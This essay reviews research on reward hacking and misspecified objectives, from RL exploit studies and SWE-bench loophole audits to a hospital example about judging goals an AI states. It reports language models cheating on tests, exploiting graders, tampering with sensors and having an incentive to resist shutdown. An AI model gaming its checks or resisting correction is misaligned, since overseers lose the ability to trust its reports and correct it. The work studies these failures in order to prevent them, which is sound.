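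In all four runs with a blocked pattern, the model found another pattern to exploit. In two of them, the blocked pattern was the one the model had exploited first in the original run, and blocking it delayed exploitation by only 10 and 20 steps.

### What the grader's flaws leave out

The one prediction that failed did so because the model had almost nothing to gain from switching to the predicted pattern. The grader accepted the pattern 30 percent of the time, but it also accepted 26 percent of the model's ordinary answers.

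The training algorithm makes this comparison at every step. For each problem the model writes eight answers, and the algorithm scores each one relative to the group. If the grader accepts a share q of the eight, each accepted answer gets a score of

√(7(1 − q) / 8q)

If an exploit is the only one of the eight answers that the grader accepts, it scores about 2.5. If the grader also accepts four honest answers, the exploit scores about 0.7. Exploits should therefore score highest on problems that the model usually gets wrong. Lyu and colleagues trained the model separately on hard problems, which it had solved once or twice in eight attempts, and on easy ones, which it had solved five to seven times. All the exploitation happened on the hard problems. On the easy ones, even patterns with an exposure of up to 9.4, nearly three times that of the winning pattern in the example, never became common.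 A designer could not learn this by studying the grader alone, because it depends on the problems and the training algorithm.

Exposure also predicts only the first exploit. In three of the six runs with two patterns, the second pattern had replaced the first by step 300, even though the second pattern's starting exposure was below 1.5. In two of these runs, the model first learned to answer with a lone curly bracket, which the grader accepted 69 percent of the time. Once most answers were brackets, an occasional "Thought process:" did better than the other answers in its group, because the grader accepted it 86 percent of the time. A designer predicting the outcome of a long run should therefore give more weight to how often the grader accepts each pattern.

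The larger limit is that exposure can predict whether the optimizer will find an exploit only if someone has already identified that exploit. Lyu and colleagues took their 14 patterns from earlier research and planted them in the model, although the graders' flaws were real. Without planting, the model had produced any of the 14 in only 19 of 174,760 answers. Even a grader that accepted all of them would have given an exposure below 0.03, and no pattern in the main runs took off at an exposure below 1.92. The experiment also used a single model with 1.5 billion parameters, which is small by current standards, and runs of only 300 steps. A larger model in a longer run might produce a pattern that nobody had thought to count.

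### Predicting when exploitation takes over

A designer who can't close every loophole may still want to know how long she can train a model before it exploits one in most of its answers. Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026), in *SimHack*, tried to predict the first training step at which at least half of a model's answers are exploits. They trained models on programming problems with a deliberate loophole. They told the models in the prompt that a function called `run_tests()` would evaluate the solution, but didn't show them the function. A model could write its own `run_tests()`, and it earned the full reward if its solution passed either the real tests or its own.

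How often a model cheated before training was a poor predictor of how soon it reached the halfway point. Some models that cheated more at the start took longer to reach it. The same starting model also reached it at very different times when the researchers changed the order of the problems, the size of each training update or the number of answers per problem. This doesn't contradict the results on exposure, which compared patterns competing within a single run, where all these settings are the same.

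Deng and colleagues therefore simulated training without training a language model. For each problem, their simulator stores the chances that the model will write a correct answer, an exploit or something else. At every step it samples answers, then raises or lowers these chances according to which answers earned a reward. When an exploit succeeds on one problem, it can become more likely on others. The researchers estimated the size of these effects from ten real runs with a 0.6-billion-parameter model, then predicted the results of eight training setups for a 4-billion-parameter model.

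The simulator's predictions of the typical halfway point were off by 11.3 percent on average. Predictions based on five real runs of the same setup were off by 23.5 percent, presumably because results varied so much from run to run that five is a small sample. In one of the eight setups both errors were zero, probably because exploitation never took over before the runs ended. Without that setup, the simulator's average error is 12.9 percent. The ten small runs took about 133 hours of GPU time, less than three runs with the larger model take.

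The researchers then used the simulator to compare orders for presenting the problems. In real training, the four they chose delayed the halfway point by an average of 96.6 percent compared with four ordinary orders. Starting with easy problems, a common practice, led exploitation to take over earlier than many other orders did. One possible reason is that the hard problems then come late, when the model has already learned the exploit and has few correct answers to compete with it. This fits the finding that exploits are most advantageous on hard problems.

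All this depends on knowing the loophole. The program that labeled the answers would have missed any exploit of a flaw that the researchers hadn't built in, as would the detector that Roth and colleagues used on their text-based games.

### Language models that search for loopholes

Designers can now ask a language model to extend the list of exploits. In *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, Rajan (2026) had models attack 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, the set of bug-fixing problems that OpenAI's reviewers had approved. The attacking model saw the bug description, the tests and the first 30 lines of the official fix. It then wrote up to three code changes meant to pass the tests without fixing the bug. Rajan ran each passing change alongside the official fix on a range of inputs, and counted a task as hackable if the results differed.

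Claude Sonnet 4 found a code change that exploited a loophole in the tests for 11 of the 49 tasks, or 22.4 percent. Claude Sonnet 5.5, a newer model given the same instructions, averaged 57.8 percent over three attempts. One of the changes checked whether either of two particular tests was running, and left the bug in place only then. Both models had the same tests, so the number of loopholes found depends on the searcher as well as the tests. Someone relying on the older model would have considered the other 38 tasks sound.

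These percentages probably overstate the problem, since a change that behaves differently from the official fix may be a legitimate alternative. If we count only differences on inputs mentioned in the bug description, the rates fall to 8.2 percent for the older model and 21.8 percent for the newer one. The attacking models also raised false alarms. When Sonnet 5.5 didn't see the official fix, 28 of its 91 passing "exploits" were the official fix.

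Repairing the loopholes was harder than exploiting them. Rajan had Sonnet 4 write new tests to block the exploits, and 65 of the 105 tests that gave a clear result rejected the official fix. In one version of the experiment, a language model judge rated seven of eight tasks as repaired, but when Rajan ran the new tests, only one was.

Human engineers also left loopholes in a benchmark they repaired. The SWE-bench Pro team spent 404 engineer-hours repairing or removing 480 of the 731 tasks in its set of hard programming tasks. Rajan then had Sonnet 5.5 attack a sample of 100 tasks from the repaired version, and it found exploits in 23. One exploit was a lookup table with an entry for each of the 16 queries in the tests. Rajan could close all 23 loopholes with tests that reject the exploit and accept the official solution, so the hard part was finding them.

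Making simple changes to correct results can expose loopholes that a model trying to cheat misses. On a set of scientific tasks, a model that had up to an hour per task to cheat failed on all 61 that it finished. Rajan also took the correct results for 40 tasks and spoiled them, for example by scaling the numbers or shuffling the rows, which requires no language model. Five of the graders accepted clearly wrong results.

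Many of the loopholes these searches find may never matter. On another benchmark, DeepSWE, Sonnet 5.5 found exploits for 9 of 112 tasks. Rajan also checked 1,344 passing solutions from the five highest-scoring models he could examine and confirmed only 12 as wrong. That count is a lower bound and relies on language models' judgments, with no human labels.

Designers can also test a reward directly, without an optimizer or an attacker that improvises. *HERALD* (2026) does this for rewards that train models to search for information and cite it. These rewards usually add up separate terms for the correctness of the answer, the evidence, the format of the citations and the resources used in searching. The method checks whether an answer that breaks the rules gets a higher total than one that follows them, much as Knox added up the points for a crash and for a parked car. Adding more penalties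 did not reliably fix the problem, because some attacks still worked against a broader and stricter reward.

### Reading an objective as evidence of intent

Earlier researchers had looked for ways to make a missed loophole less harmful. In *Inverse Reward Design*, Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) proposed that a robot should treat its written reward as evidence of what the designer wants, rather than as its definition. In their example, a designer named Alice programs a robot to reach a target quickly while staying off the grass. She expects only grass and dirt, so her reward doesn't mention lava. A robot that takes the reward literally will drive through lava if that is the shortest way.

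The method assumes that Alice chose a reward that works well in the environment she had in mind. In symbols, the probability that she writes a particular reward is proportional to

exp(β × V)

Here V is the value to Alice of the behavior that this reward produces in the environment she had in mind, and β measures how good she is at writing rewards. The robot then infers what she might want from the reward she wrote. Since her environment had no lava, a reward that punishes lava heavily would have produced the same behavior there as one that ignores it, so the reward she wrote is no evidence of whether she wants the robot to avoid lava.

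Suppose each step costs 1 point, and the robot can reach the target in 6 steps by crossing one square of lava or in 10 steps by going around. The costs of lava in this table are invented:

| What crossing lava might cost Alice | Total for the short way | Total for the long way |
|---|---|---|
| 0 points | −6 | −10 |
| 5 points | −11 | −10 |
| 20 points | −26 | −10 |

The written reward corresponds to the top row, where the short way is better. A cautious robot goes around, because its worst case is −10 that way and −26 the short way. In simulations, robots that planned this way entered the lava less often than robots that took the reward literally. This was still true when they had no lava detector and had to rely on 50 raw sensor readings, although they did worse when Alice had based her reward on software that sorted everything into grass, dirt or target.

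This approach requires a record of what Alice had in mind, but it doesn't require her to foresee lava. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a robot that avoids everything unfamiliar will avoid a pot of gold as well as lava. They tested the method only on simulated designers. Their formula also assumes that designers' mistakes are random, but Booth's participants made a systematic mistake when they rated states without adding up totals.

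The method also would not have helped with CoastRunners. It guards against failures in environments that differ from the one the designer considered, but OpenAI chose the game's score as the reward for the same course on which the boat later circled. Because the method assumes that a reward produces roughly the right behavior in its original environment, it would have treated the circling as evidence of what OpenAI wanted.

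### Showing designers where a reward might fail

Software can also use uncertainty about what a designer wants to decide what to ask her. He and Dragan (2021) built a tool that does this in *Assisted Robust Reward Design*. It keeps a set of rewards that the designer might have in mind, given what she has written so far, and looks for a new situation in which her response would narrow the set the most. She watches how the robot behaves in that situation under her current reward, then revises the reward.

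The researchers tested the software with 14 robotics experts from their own university, who designed rewards for a simulated car that had to merge into the leftmost lane. The reward was a weighted sum of six terms, such as speed and distance from other vehicles. After ten minutes of practice, the experts revised their rewards over four rounds, using new traffic situations that came from the software, a random draw or a ranking by difficulty. Situations ranked as harder if other vehicles and obstacles were closer. The researchers then tested the rewards in situations that the experts hadn't seen, and counted seven kinds of fault, including collisions and leaving the road. Rewards revised with the software's help led to the fewest faults on average.

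Difficult traffic was not the best test of a reward. In one of the software's examples, the car crashed on a nearly empty road. The experts gave some of their worst ratings to drives in which the car narrowly avoided a collision without committing any of the seven faults. They could evidently recognize a bad drive that no one had written a rule against, as the geologist did with Schoenauer's piles of rocks.

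The tool is a faster form of repair that exposes failures early, when they do no harm. It needs many realistic situations, which He and Dragan had because their driving task was so simple, and it can't reveal a failure that occurs only in situations it wasn't given. The study was also small, with 36 reward designs.

### Why a good trial run does not settle the matter

The driving tool, like Carla's ten-minute trial of the parcel arm, helps only if the bad behavior appears early. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) showed how such checks can fail. They wrote nine deliberately flawed rewards for four simulated tasks: controlling traffic, responding to COVID, giving insulin to a diabetic patient and playing the Atari game Riverraid. They then trained neural networks of different sizes on these rewards. The largest had between a hundred and ten thousand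 times as many parameters as the smallest.

In the traffic task, a network controlled cars that were trying to join a busy highway. The designers wanted short journeys, but the reward was the average speed of all the cars. Smaller networks let their cars merge, which slowed the others slightly. Larger networks stopped their cars on the ramp, which scored higher even though those cars never completed their journeys. In an invented example, 20 cars are on the highway at 30 meters per second, and letting one more join would slow everyone to 28. If that car stops instead, the average speed is (20 × 30 + 0) / 21, or about 28.6.

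A designer who had tested the reward on a small neural network would have seen sensible merging and concluded that the reward worked. Plotting the results for several network sizes might not have warned her either, because the behavior changed suddenly. Of the nine rewards, five led to worse results on the true goal as networks grew, and in four of those cases the behavior changed abruptly. The measured reward and the true goal were usually strongly correlated even in these cases, so checking the correlation would have been falsely reassuring.

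Pan and colleagues wrote flawed rewards on purpose, so they had more reason than most designers to expect exploits, but they still failed to foresee one. In Riverraid, they rewarded the plane for staying alive while shooting as little as possible. Some agents found a simulator bug that kept the plane still, and therefore safe, at the start of the level while time went on. Four of the nine flaws they planted did no harm as the networks grew.

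They also tested whether software could flag problems by comparing a new network with a smaller one that people had already approved. None of their detectors worked reliably, and each performed close to random guessing on at least one task.

These networks were tiny compared with today's language models, and newer results are mixed on whether small trials can stand in for large runs. Deng and colleagues used a small model to predict a larger one quite accurately, but both models could write their own `run_tests()`, so the small runs contained the exploit. In Pan's traffic task, a simulator based on the small networks would have had no stopped cars to learn from. Rajan's attacks on programming tests also suggest that weaker models can miss exploits, since the newer model broke tests that had withstood the older one. A trial run is most informative when its optimizer is at least as capable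 as the one the designer will finally use, but a designer about to train her strongest model doesn't have such an optimizer.

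## What this implies for goals that an AI states

Suppose an AI system that will help run a hospital ward tells its developers, "I want patients to report less pain," and it is telling the truth. Someone has to decide whether to let the system pursue this goal. That person, the *reviewer*, is in much the same position as a designer who has written an objective but not yet run it. Designers' failures to spot loopholes therefore suggest an argument about reviewers:

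1. Designers understood their own objectives at least as well as a reviewer would understand a goal that an AI states.
2. Designers often failed to foresee how an optimizer would exploit their objectives.
3. Judging a stated goal takes the same skill, which is working out what a capable system would do to achieve it.
4. A reviewer would work under conditions that are no easier.

The conclusion is that a reviewer could understand every word of an honestly stated goal and still miss the danger in it.

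This conclusion is only that reviewers could make such a mistake, and a few well-documented cases are nearly enough to support it. A stronger conclusion, that reviewers could not reliably tell safe goals from dangerous ones, depends on how often they would be wrong and is harder to defend.

### The argument in print

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom imagines a programmer who wants an AI system to promote a human value such as happiness and has to find a mathematical function that captures it. One way this can go wrong is *perverse instantiation*, in which the system achieves its goal in a way its programmers did not intend. *Superintelligence 12*, an online reading guide to the chapter, gives the example of a system asked to make people smile that does so by manipulating their facial muscles or brain chemistry. According to the guide, such an intelligent system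 would know what people meant, but its goal would still be smiles. A commentary on the book published by IEET, a think tank on emerging technology, attributes such oversights partly to human biases, which may prevent programmers from anticipating every way to achieve a goal.

Stuart Russell (2019), who co-authored the theorem on shaping rewards, argued in the New York Times that people lose if they give the wrong objective to a machine more intelligent than they are. In *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong*, an IEEE Spectrum article adapted from his book *Human Compatible*, he added that people can't fully specify the objective or anticipate the harm a wrong one will do.

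The argument about reviewers is closest to Arbital's account of unforeseen maxima, in which the AI system has an option that the programmer never considered. All these arguments concern goals that people give to machines, but they extend easily to goals that a machine reports, because the person reading such a goal also has to work out what would best achieve it.

The philosopher Leonard Dung (2023), in *Current cases of AI misalignment and their implications for future risks*, distinguishes being surprised that a system is misaligned from being surprised by how it is misaligned. He thinks the CoastRunners team was surprised in both ways, while ChatGPT's designers knew it would make false statements but not which prompts would cause which problems. He expects misalignment to become harder to predict as systems become more capable, and expects a system far more intelligent than people to find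 every possible exploit.

Dung acknowledges that two examples can't reveal every feature of misalignment. He chose them because the systems misbehaved, so they have the same weakness as the published lists of exploits. His prediction about far more intelligent systems also goes well beyond the behavior of today's optimizers, which often miss available loopholes.

### One stated goal, worked through

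Suppose the ward has ten patients, and every morning a nurse asks them to rate their pain from 0 to 10. Five patients answer 8 and five answer 4. The table shows invented results for some things the system might do.

| What the system does | Average score | Sum of scores | What happens to patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 6 | 60 | No change |
| Improves treatment, which lowers every score by 2 | 4 | 40 | All feel less pain |
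| Sedates the five patients in most pain, so they can't answer | 4 | 20 | Five feel nothing but sleep all day |
| Warns that high scores delay discharge, which lowers every score by 3 | 3 | 30 | All feel the same pain as before |

If the system's goal is based on the average score, the warning works best, and if it is based on the sum, sedation does. Treatment is not the best option in either case. The reviewer could foresee this with any of the four degrees of precision that apply to designers.

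**Expecting trouble.** She might write, "This goal may turn out badly for patients." She could write the same about any goal without reading it.

A reviewer who can name the kind of failure might write that scores could fall without pain falling, or that pain could fall while patients suffer in some other way. Russell (2014), in *Of myths and moonshine*, gives a reason to expect the second failure. When an objective depends on only some of the variables, a system that optimizes it will often push the others to extremes. The goal doesn't include how long patients are awake, so a system that gains anything from sedating them has no reason to stop. A reviewer with this much foresight already knows what to monitor, and can ask nurses to judge patients' pain independently and count the hours patients are awake.

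She might name an exploit by writing, "It will sedate the patients who give the highest scores." If she had a written formula, as a designer does, she could calculate whether this would better satisfy the objective. But the system's stated goal doesn't specify whether the average or the sum matters, or how to count a patient who doesn't answer, so she has to ask.

The designer might write, "Within a month it will be warning patients against high scores." To predict this, she needs to know what the system can do, how hard it will search for ways to lower the scores, and what it means by its own words. A system that can only send messages can't sedate patients, but it could still send that warning.

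This example makes foresight look easier than it is, partly because the word "report" hints at the problem and partly because the example follows many stories about loopholes. If the goal were "I want patients to be in less pain," the warning would no longer achieve it, but sedation would. Arbital calls this pattern the *nearest unblocked strategy*: when a designer penalizes one bad option, the next best option is often a similar one that is still bad. Similarly, the creatures that Krcah evolved for jumping replaced motionless towers with somersaults.

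### What designers knew about their objectives

Most designers could work out exactly what score a given behavior would earn, at least in the environment as they understood it. The reviewer has only a sentence, which may be an honest summary of something far more complicated. A person who says "I want my children to be happy" is telling the truth but leaving out hundreds of qualifications. The reviewer may reject an AI system's goal because of dangers that its unstated qualifications exclude, or approve it without knowing about its odd exceptions. The argument's first premise understates her difficulty in this respect.

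One objection is that many designers, such as Feldt and the Freiburg team, understood their objective but misunderstood the environment. Flaws in the wording, such as the sorting tests that accepted an empty list, are therefore clearer evidence that designers miss loopholes in their own objectives.

The objection weakens the evidence but doesn't make the reviewer's task easier, because she also has to predict what will happen in an environment she doesn't fully understand. A hospital has patients, staff, suppliers, insurers and a lot of software. If the system can change the database that stores the pain scores, she has the same problem as the researchers whose programs deleted the files of correct answers.

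But the reviewer also has some advantages. Real bodies don't gain energy from twitching, so one class of simulator exploits disappears. Most adults know what pain is like, and people who work on wards have seen patients hide it, so they may be better at imagining how a pain score could mislead than Sims was at imagining how his simulator's arithmetic could go wrong. How reviewers compare with designers therefore depends on the goal. A reviewer would have much less experience to draw on if a system's stated goal were to compress its sensory data, as Schmidhuber proposed.

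### How often reviewers would have to fail

In the second premise, that designers often failed, the word "often" has the weakest support. The best figure, 53 percent, comes from a small group of people in the experiment by Booth and colleagues, and the published lists of exploits include no rate.

The modest conclusion still holds, because it requires only that competent people sometimes miss exploits. The stronger conclusion depends on the share of dangerous goals that a careful reviewer would approve, which nobody has measured.

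How reliable reviewers need to be also depends on how many goals they review and how much harm a mistake would do. Suppose reviewers approve 1 dangerous goal in 20 and see 20 dangerous goals over the years. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that they approve at least one is 1 − 0.95<sup>20</sup>, or 64 percent. With 1 mistake in 100, it is still 18 percent. Either error rate would be acceptable if a mistake meant withdrawing a faulty scheduling program, but not if a single mistake could be permanent. People may therefore agree about how good reviewers are but disagree about whether to rely on them.

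### Reviewers and authors

A reviewer might search harder for loopholes than the designer, who usually wants the objective to work so that the run can start. Many designers in the famous cases don't seem to have searched at all. A hospital could hire reviewers to look for dangers and pay them for each one they find. Outsiders sometimes notice what designers miss. Yudkowsky named an exploit of Schmidhuber's goal during a question session, and Fredkin, if Branwen is right, was in the audience when he raised the problem with the tank photographs.

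We can't get a rate from these two stories either, because nobody records the questions that outsiders fail to ask. Better evidence comes from the engineers who checked programming benchmarks. OpenAI's reviewers missed many flaws in SWE-bench Verified, but those flaws mostly caused good work to be rejected, whereas a reviewer of goals is looking for bad behavior that would succeed. The team that repaired SWE-bench Pro did have to look for such behavior, and Rajan's attacks still exploited its repaired tests. Both results suggest that people miss many flaws even when they search for them deliberately. No study seems to have compared how well authors and reviewers find loopholes in the same objective.

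Reviewers may also share some of the authors' habits. Arbital explains Schmidhuber's oversight by the tendency of people to search for options they would like themselves, and this applies to anyone who sympathizes with the goal. Arbital also describes an "apple pie problem", in which people find it hard to accept criticism of a goal because they are attached to the noble idea behind it. A reviewer who has spent her career relieving pain may be the best judge of a ward and still be slow to find fault with a system whose goal is also to relieve pain.

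One remedy is to give someone the job of disagreeing. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center, describes its research as a game between a "builder", who proposes a way to train an AI system, and a "breaker", who has to describe a plausible situation in which it would fail. The breaker doesn't have to show that the failure is likely. Reviewers could use the same game for the goals an AI states. It would help them name exploits but would also produce long lists of false alarms, like David's hundred ways for the robot arm to cheat.

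### Goals in ordinary language

Philosophers Simon Goldstein and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini dispute the comparison between a reward function and a goal stated in words. Their paper *Language Agents Reduce the Risk of Existential Catastrophe* discusses *language agents*, which combine a language model with files of ordinary sentences that serve as the agent's beliefs, desires and plans. The program gives these sentences to the language model, which works out a plan from them. In one experiment they describe, such agents lived in a simulated town called Smallville. An agent whose goal was to run in a local election spent the day persuading the other residents to vote for him.

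Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue that designers of language agents avoid the problem of badly specified rewards. A designer who wants a boat to win a race can write "Try to win the race", and an agent with this goal has no reason to circle in a lagoon hitting targets. An agent told to stack red Lego bricks on blue ones would not flip the red ones over, because a good language model would not interpret the instruction that way. On this view, the hospital system would understand "I want patients to report less pain" as a nurse would, and all the listed exploits would be misreadings that no competent speaker of English would make.

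This is the most serious objection to the argument, and it seems right about many goals. The word "race" carries much background that the CoastRunners score lacked. But ordinary language also leaves things open. PromptRiskDB's *Natural Language Underspecifies Goals*, an entry in a database of AI risks, repeats a warning that a goal written in a prompt is still underspecified, even though language may express goals more richly than a hand-written objective. The goal "less pain" doesn't specify how much drowsiness is acceptable in exchange, and nurses disagree about that.

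A system may also understand a sentence perfectly and do something else. METR and Roth and colleagues found newer language models cheating on tasks that people had set in words, and some of Roth's models acknowledged the rules before breaking them. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini consider the possibility that the underlying language model has goals of its own, but reply that it has no reason to mislead because it doesn't know its output is steering an agent. That reply is weaker today, because developers train language models directly on tasks in which they act, such as repairing software.

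These results concern goals that people gave to a system. A system that honestly states its own goal can't be secretly pursuing something unrelated, but it's unclear how much honesty requires. Suppose a system says, "I want patients to report less pain." If it wants low pain scores by any means and knows the reviewer will think it wants to relieve pain, the sentence is literally true but badly misleading. If honesty requires only literal truth, the reviewer has to consider every way the sentence could come true, as a designer does with a formula. If honesty also requires the system to correct misunderstandings it can foresee, the usual meaning is probably the right one, and much of the comparison with reward functions fails.

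### Goals that a system does not maximize

Most exploits came from optimizers that kept whatever scored highest. A system can have a goal without pursuing it that hard, just as a doctor who wants her patients to be comfortable still goes home at six. AI Frontiers' *Today's AIs Aren't Paperclip Maximizers. That Doesn't Mean They're Not Risky* makes this point about current systems.

*How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be* applies a similar point to safety, in reply to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, whose book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* argues that AI systems will have alien motivations. The essay accepts that alien motivations, and even slightly flawed human ones, are a problem in a system that pursues long-term outcomes and optimizes for them extremely hard. But it denies that anyone needs to build such a system, and finds the concern less worrying for systems of intermediate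 ability. If that is right, the reviewer's task is easier, because she only has to know what the system would do with ordinary effort, not what would happen if it took its goal to the limit.

Pursuing a goal less aggressively reduces the danger but does not remove it. Suppose the hospital system accepts any plan that cuts the average score to 4, and two of the ten plans that do so rely on sedation or intimidation. A system that maximizes would choose intimidation if that gives the lowest score, while one that picks among the ten at random would choose a bad plan 20 percent of the time. Arbital makes the same point about "mild optimization", which it describes as useful only in combination with other measures.

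The reviewer also has to know how hard the system pursues its goal, which she cannot learn from the stated goal alone. A system that says "I want patients to report less pain" might make one suggestion a day or test ten thousand plans overnight. Similarly, in the traffic task that Pan and colleagues studied, designers could not have predicted from the objective alone that small networks would merge sensibly and larger ones would stop their cars on the ramp.

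### Asking the system about consequences

The designers of CoastRunners couldn't ask the boat what it would do. A reviewer can question a system that answers honestly, which may be her greatest advantage. If she asks, "How do you expect to lower the scores next month?" and the system has a plan, a truthful answer gives her both the exploit and a prediction that the system will use it. Predicting which exploit a system will find is the hardest degree of foresight for a designer, but it might be the easiest for a reviewer who can ask.

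Christiano and colleagues suggest asking about outcomes instead of plans. In their example, an AI system operates complicated machinery that protects a diamond. It searches for actions that will make the view from a camera look good to people, and some of these actions swap the diamond for a fake or tamper with the camera. The people in charge can't follow the machinery, but if they could get a truthful answer to "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?", they could reject the bad plans without understanding how the tampering worked. Christiano and colleagues like such questions partly because they are about the outside world rather than about what the AI is "trying" to do.

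On the ward, the reviewer could ask whether patients will be awake on Tuesday, and whether they would give a friend the same score that they give the nurse. She doesn't have to think of sedation or intimidation to ask either question. She needs only a list of things she cares about, which is shorter and more familiar than a list of exploits. It could still be incomplete, as the students' and mechanics' judgments of shortened fault trees suggest. But she is less likely to forget to ask whether patients are awake than to fail to imagine one particular way of putting them to sleep.

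This method has limits even if the answers are truthful, because the system can report only what it has worked out. An untrained boat couldn't have described the lagoon exploit. The hospital system might truthfully describe its current plan and discover a better exploit later, so the reviewer would have to keep asking.

Some questions also have answers that are too hard for people to judge. Christiano and colleagues say that "How good are the consequences of action A?" is far outside the questions they hope to make AI systems answer, partly because people would need ideas they don't yet have to evaluate the distant future. They propose that people judge only what happens to them over the next day or so, including which future version of themselves they would trust with the next decision. That future self then makes the next choice, and so on. They call this a rough proposal. It assumes that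 AI systems can keep people safe in the meantime, and that people who choose their future selves one step at a time will reach a good outcome.

Slow influence is harder to catch. Christiano and colleagues imagine a ten-second advertisement chosen by a brilliant marketer who wants more paperclips. Five years later, a viewer has come to love paperclips and spends her time making them, though no single day looked wrong to her. A ward could change similarly if patients gradually came to think that complaining is shameful. They would be awake and would give friends the same low scores, so the answers to both of the reviewer's questions would be reassuring. Christiano and colleagues suggest comparing many possible futures that look equally good to the person today. If she cares about paperclips in only one of them, something unusual probably happened there. The researchers don't yet know whether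 this can work.

Truthful answers are also a large assumption. Christiano and colleagues wrote their report because they did not know how to train a system to answer truthfully. A system that learns from questions people can answer might learn to report what it knows, or what a person watching the camera would believe. Both kinds of system give the same answers whenever people can't be fooled, so training on those questions would not separate them. An AI system could therefore be honest about its goal and unreliable about consequences, depending on how its developers trained it.

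### Testing, and having no second attempt

The hospital could also let the system work on one ward for a month while nurses check patients' pain independently. Most designers had the same option, and trial runs caught many exploits before they did harm. Such a trial is more informative when the system is honest, because the reviewer can ask whether it would behave differently on other wards. Ofria couldn't ask this of his organisms, which passed his test by behaving differently during it.

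A trial still can't show what the system would do with options it doesn't yet have. Arbital uses "context disaster" for cases where a system behaves well during development, when its options are limited, and badly once it gains more. If the hospital later lets the system order drugs, a month of good behavior without that power won't show whether it will use sedation.

A very capable system might fail a test in a way that leaves no chance for another. *Giving AIs safe motivations* calls the impossibility of safely and directly testing a system's motivations the most central challenge in making them safe. An article by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks, quotes Russell's view that the danger lies in "unpredictability and potential irreversibility". Dung adds a reason why errors could be permanent. A system generally achieves less of its goal if people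 switch it off or change the goal, so it has an incentive to resist. The hospital system would have this incentive if it expected scores to rise again without it, though a ward assistant probably couldn't resist.

The fourth premise therefore holds only for some systems. A reviewer who can question, test and withdraw a modest system is in a better position than most of the designers were. If the system could prevent its own withdrawal, she would be in a worse position than they were, since the CoastRunners team, for example, could watch its boat burn and then try something else.

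Russell proposes avoiding fixed goals. According to Quanta Magazine's *Artificial Intelligence Will Do What We Ask. That's a Problem* (2020), he wants machines whose only goal is to learn more about what people prefer. He expects their uncertainty to make them more deferential and lead them to look to people for guidance. If a system stated that goal, the reviewer could accept being wrong about details, since the system would let people correct it. But she would still have to judge how it learns what people prefer, and whether it might change their preferences, as the paperclip marketer did.

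### Refusing a goal and choosing between goals

A reviewer who doubts that people can foresee loopholes can refuse to run a system without naming a single exploit. When a mistake would do great harm, a general expectation of trouble is reason enough to refuse. People's failure to foresee particular exploits therefore doesn't imply that they will approve dangerous goals, since a reviewer could avoid approving any by refusing everything.

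That record would give no information about which goals are safe. Suppose a company has 100 AI systems, each with a different stated goal, and 20 of the goals are dangerous. The table compares four invented reviewers.

| Reviewer | Dangerous goals approved | Safe goals refused | Share of approved goals that are dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses every goal | 0 | 80 | None approved |
| Approves every goal | 20 | 0 | 20 percent |
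| Refuses half of the goals at random | 10 | 40 | 20 percent |
| Judges 80 percent of both kinds correctly | 4 | 16 | 6 percent |

The reviewer who refuses half the goals at random approves fewer dangerous ones than the reviewer who approves everything, but the goals she approves are just as risky on average. If a reviewer becomes more cautious without becoming more perceptive, fewer systems run, but each is as risky as before. Only the last reviewer makes the approved goals safer than the original set, because she finds something wrong with particular goals. To do that, she has to at least name the kind of failure and judge that it is more likely for one goal than for another.

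According to some arguments about AI risk, nearly any goal gives a capable system reasons to gather power and resist being switched off. If so, the content of the stated goal hardly matters, and the reviewer should refuse every system above a certain level of ability. AI Frontiers reports that the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow examined this claim in 2024 and found some truth in it, but considered it a vast overstatement that catastrophe is the default. If he is right, some goals are more dangerous than others, and it is useful to tell them apart.

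If the reviewer refuses every system, the hospital's patients lose whatever relief a safe one would have brought. Refusing a system may also fail to keep it out of use, because other organizations can approve it. Dung notes that developers have less reason to use a misaligned system because it is less useful, but that commercial and military competition would favor deploying very capable systems. Christiano and colleagues worry that if systems whose plans nobody can understand work well enough, someone will build them.

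The reviewer can also limit what the system may do, rather than approving or refusing outright. Arbital recommends starting from a small set of approved actions instead of a wide search with a few prohibitions. The hospital could let the system only suggest treatments to doctors. The system then could not order sedation, even if nobody had thought of that risk in advance. The reviewer would still have to consider its suggestions, because a doctor who trusts the system might sedate the patients on its advice.
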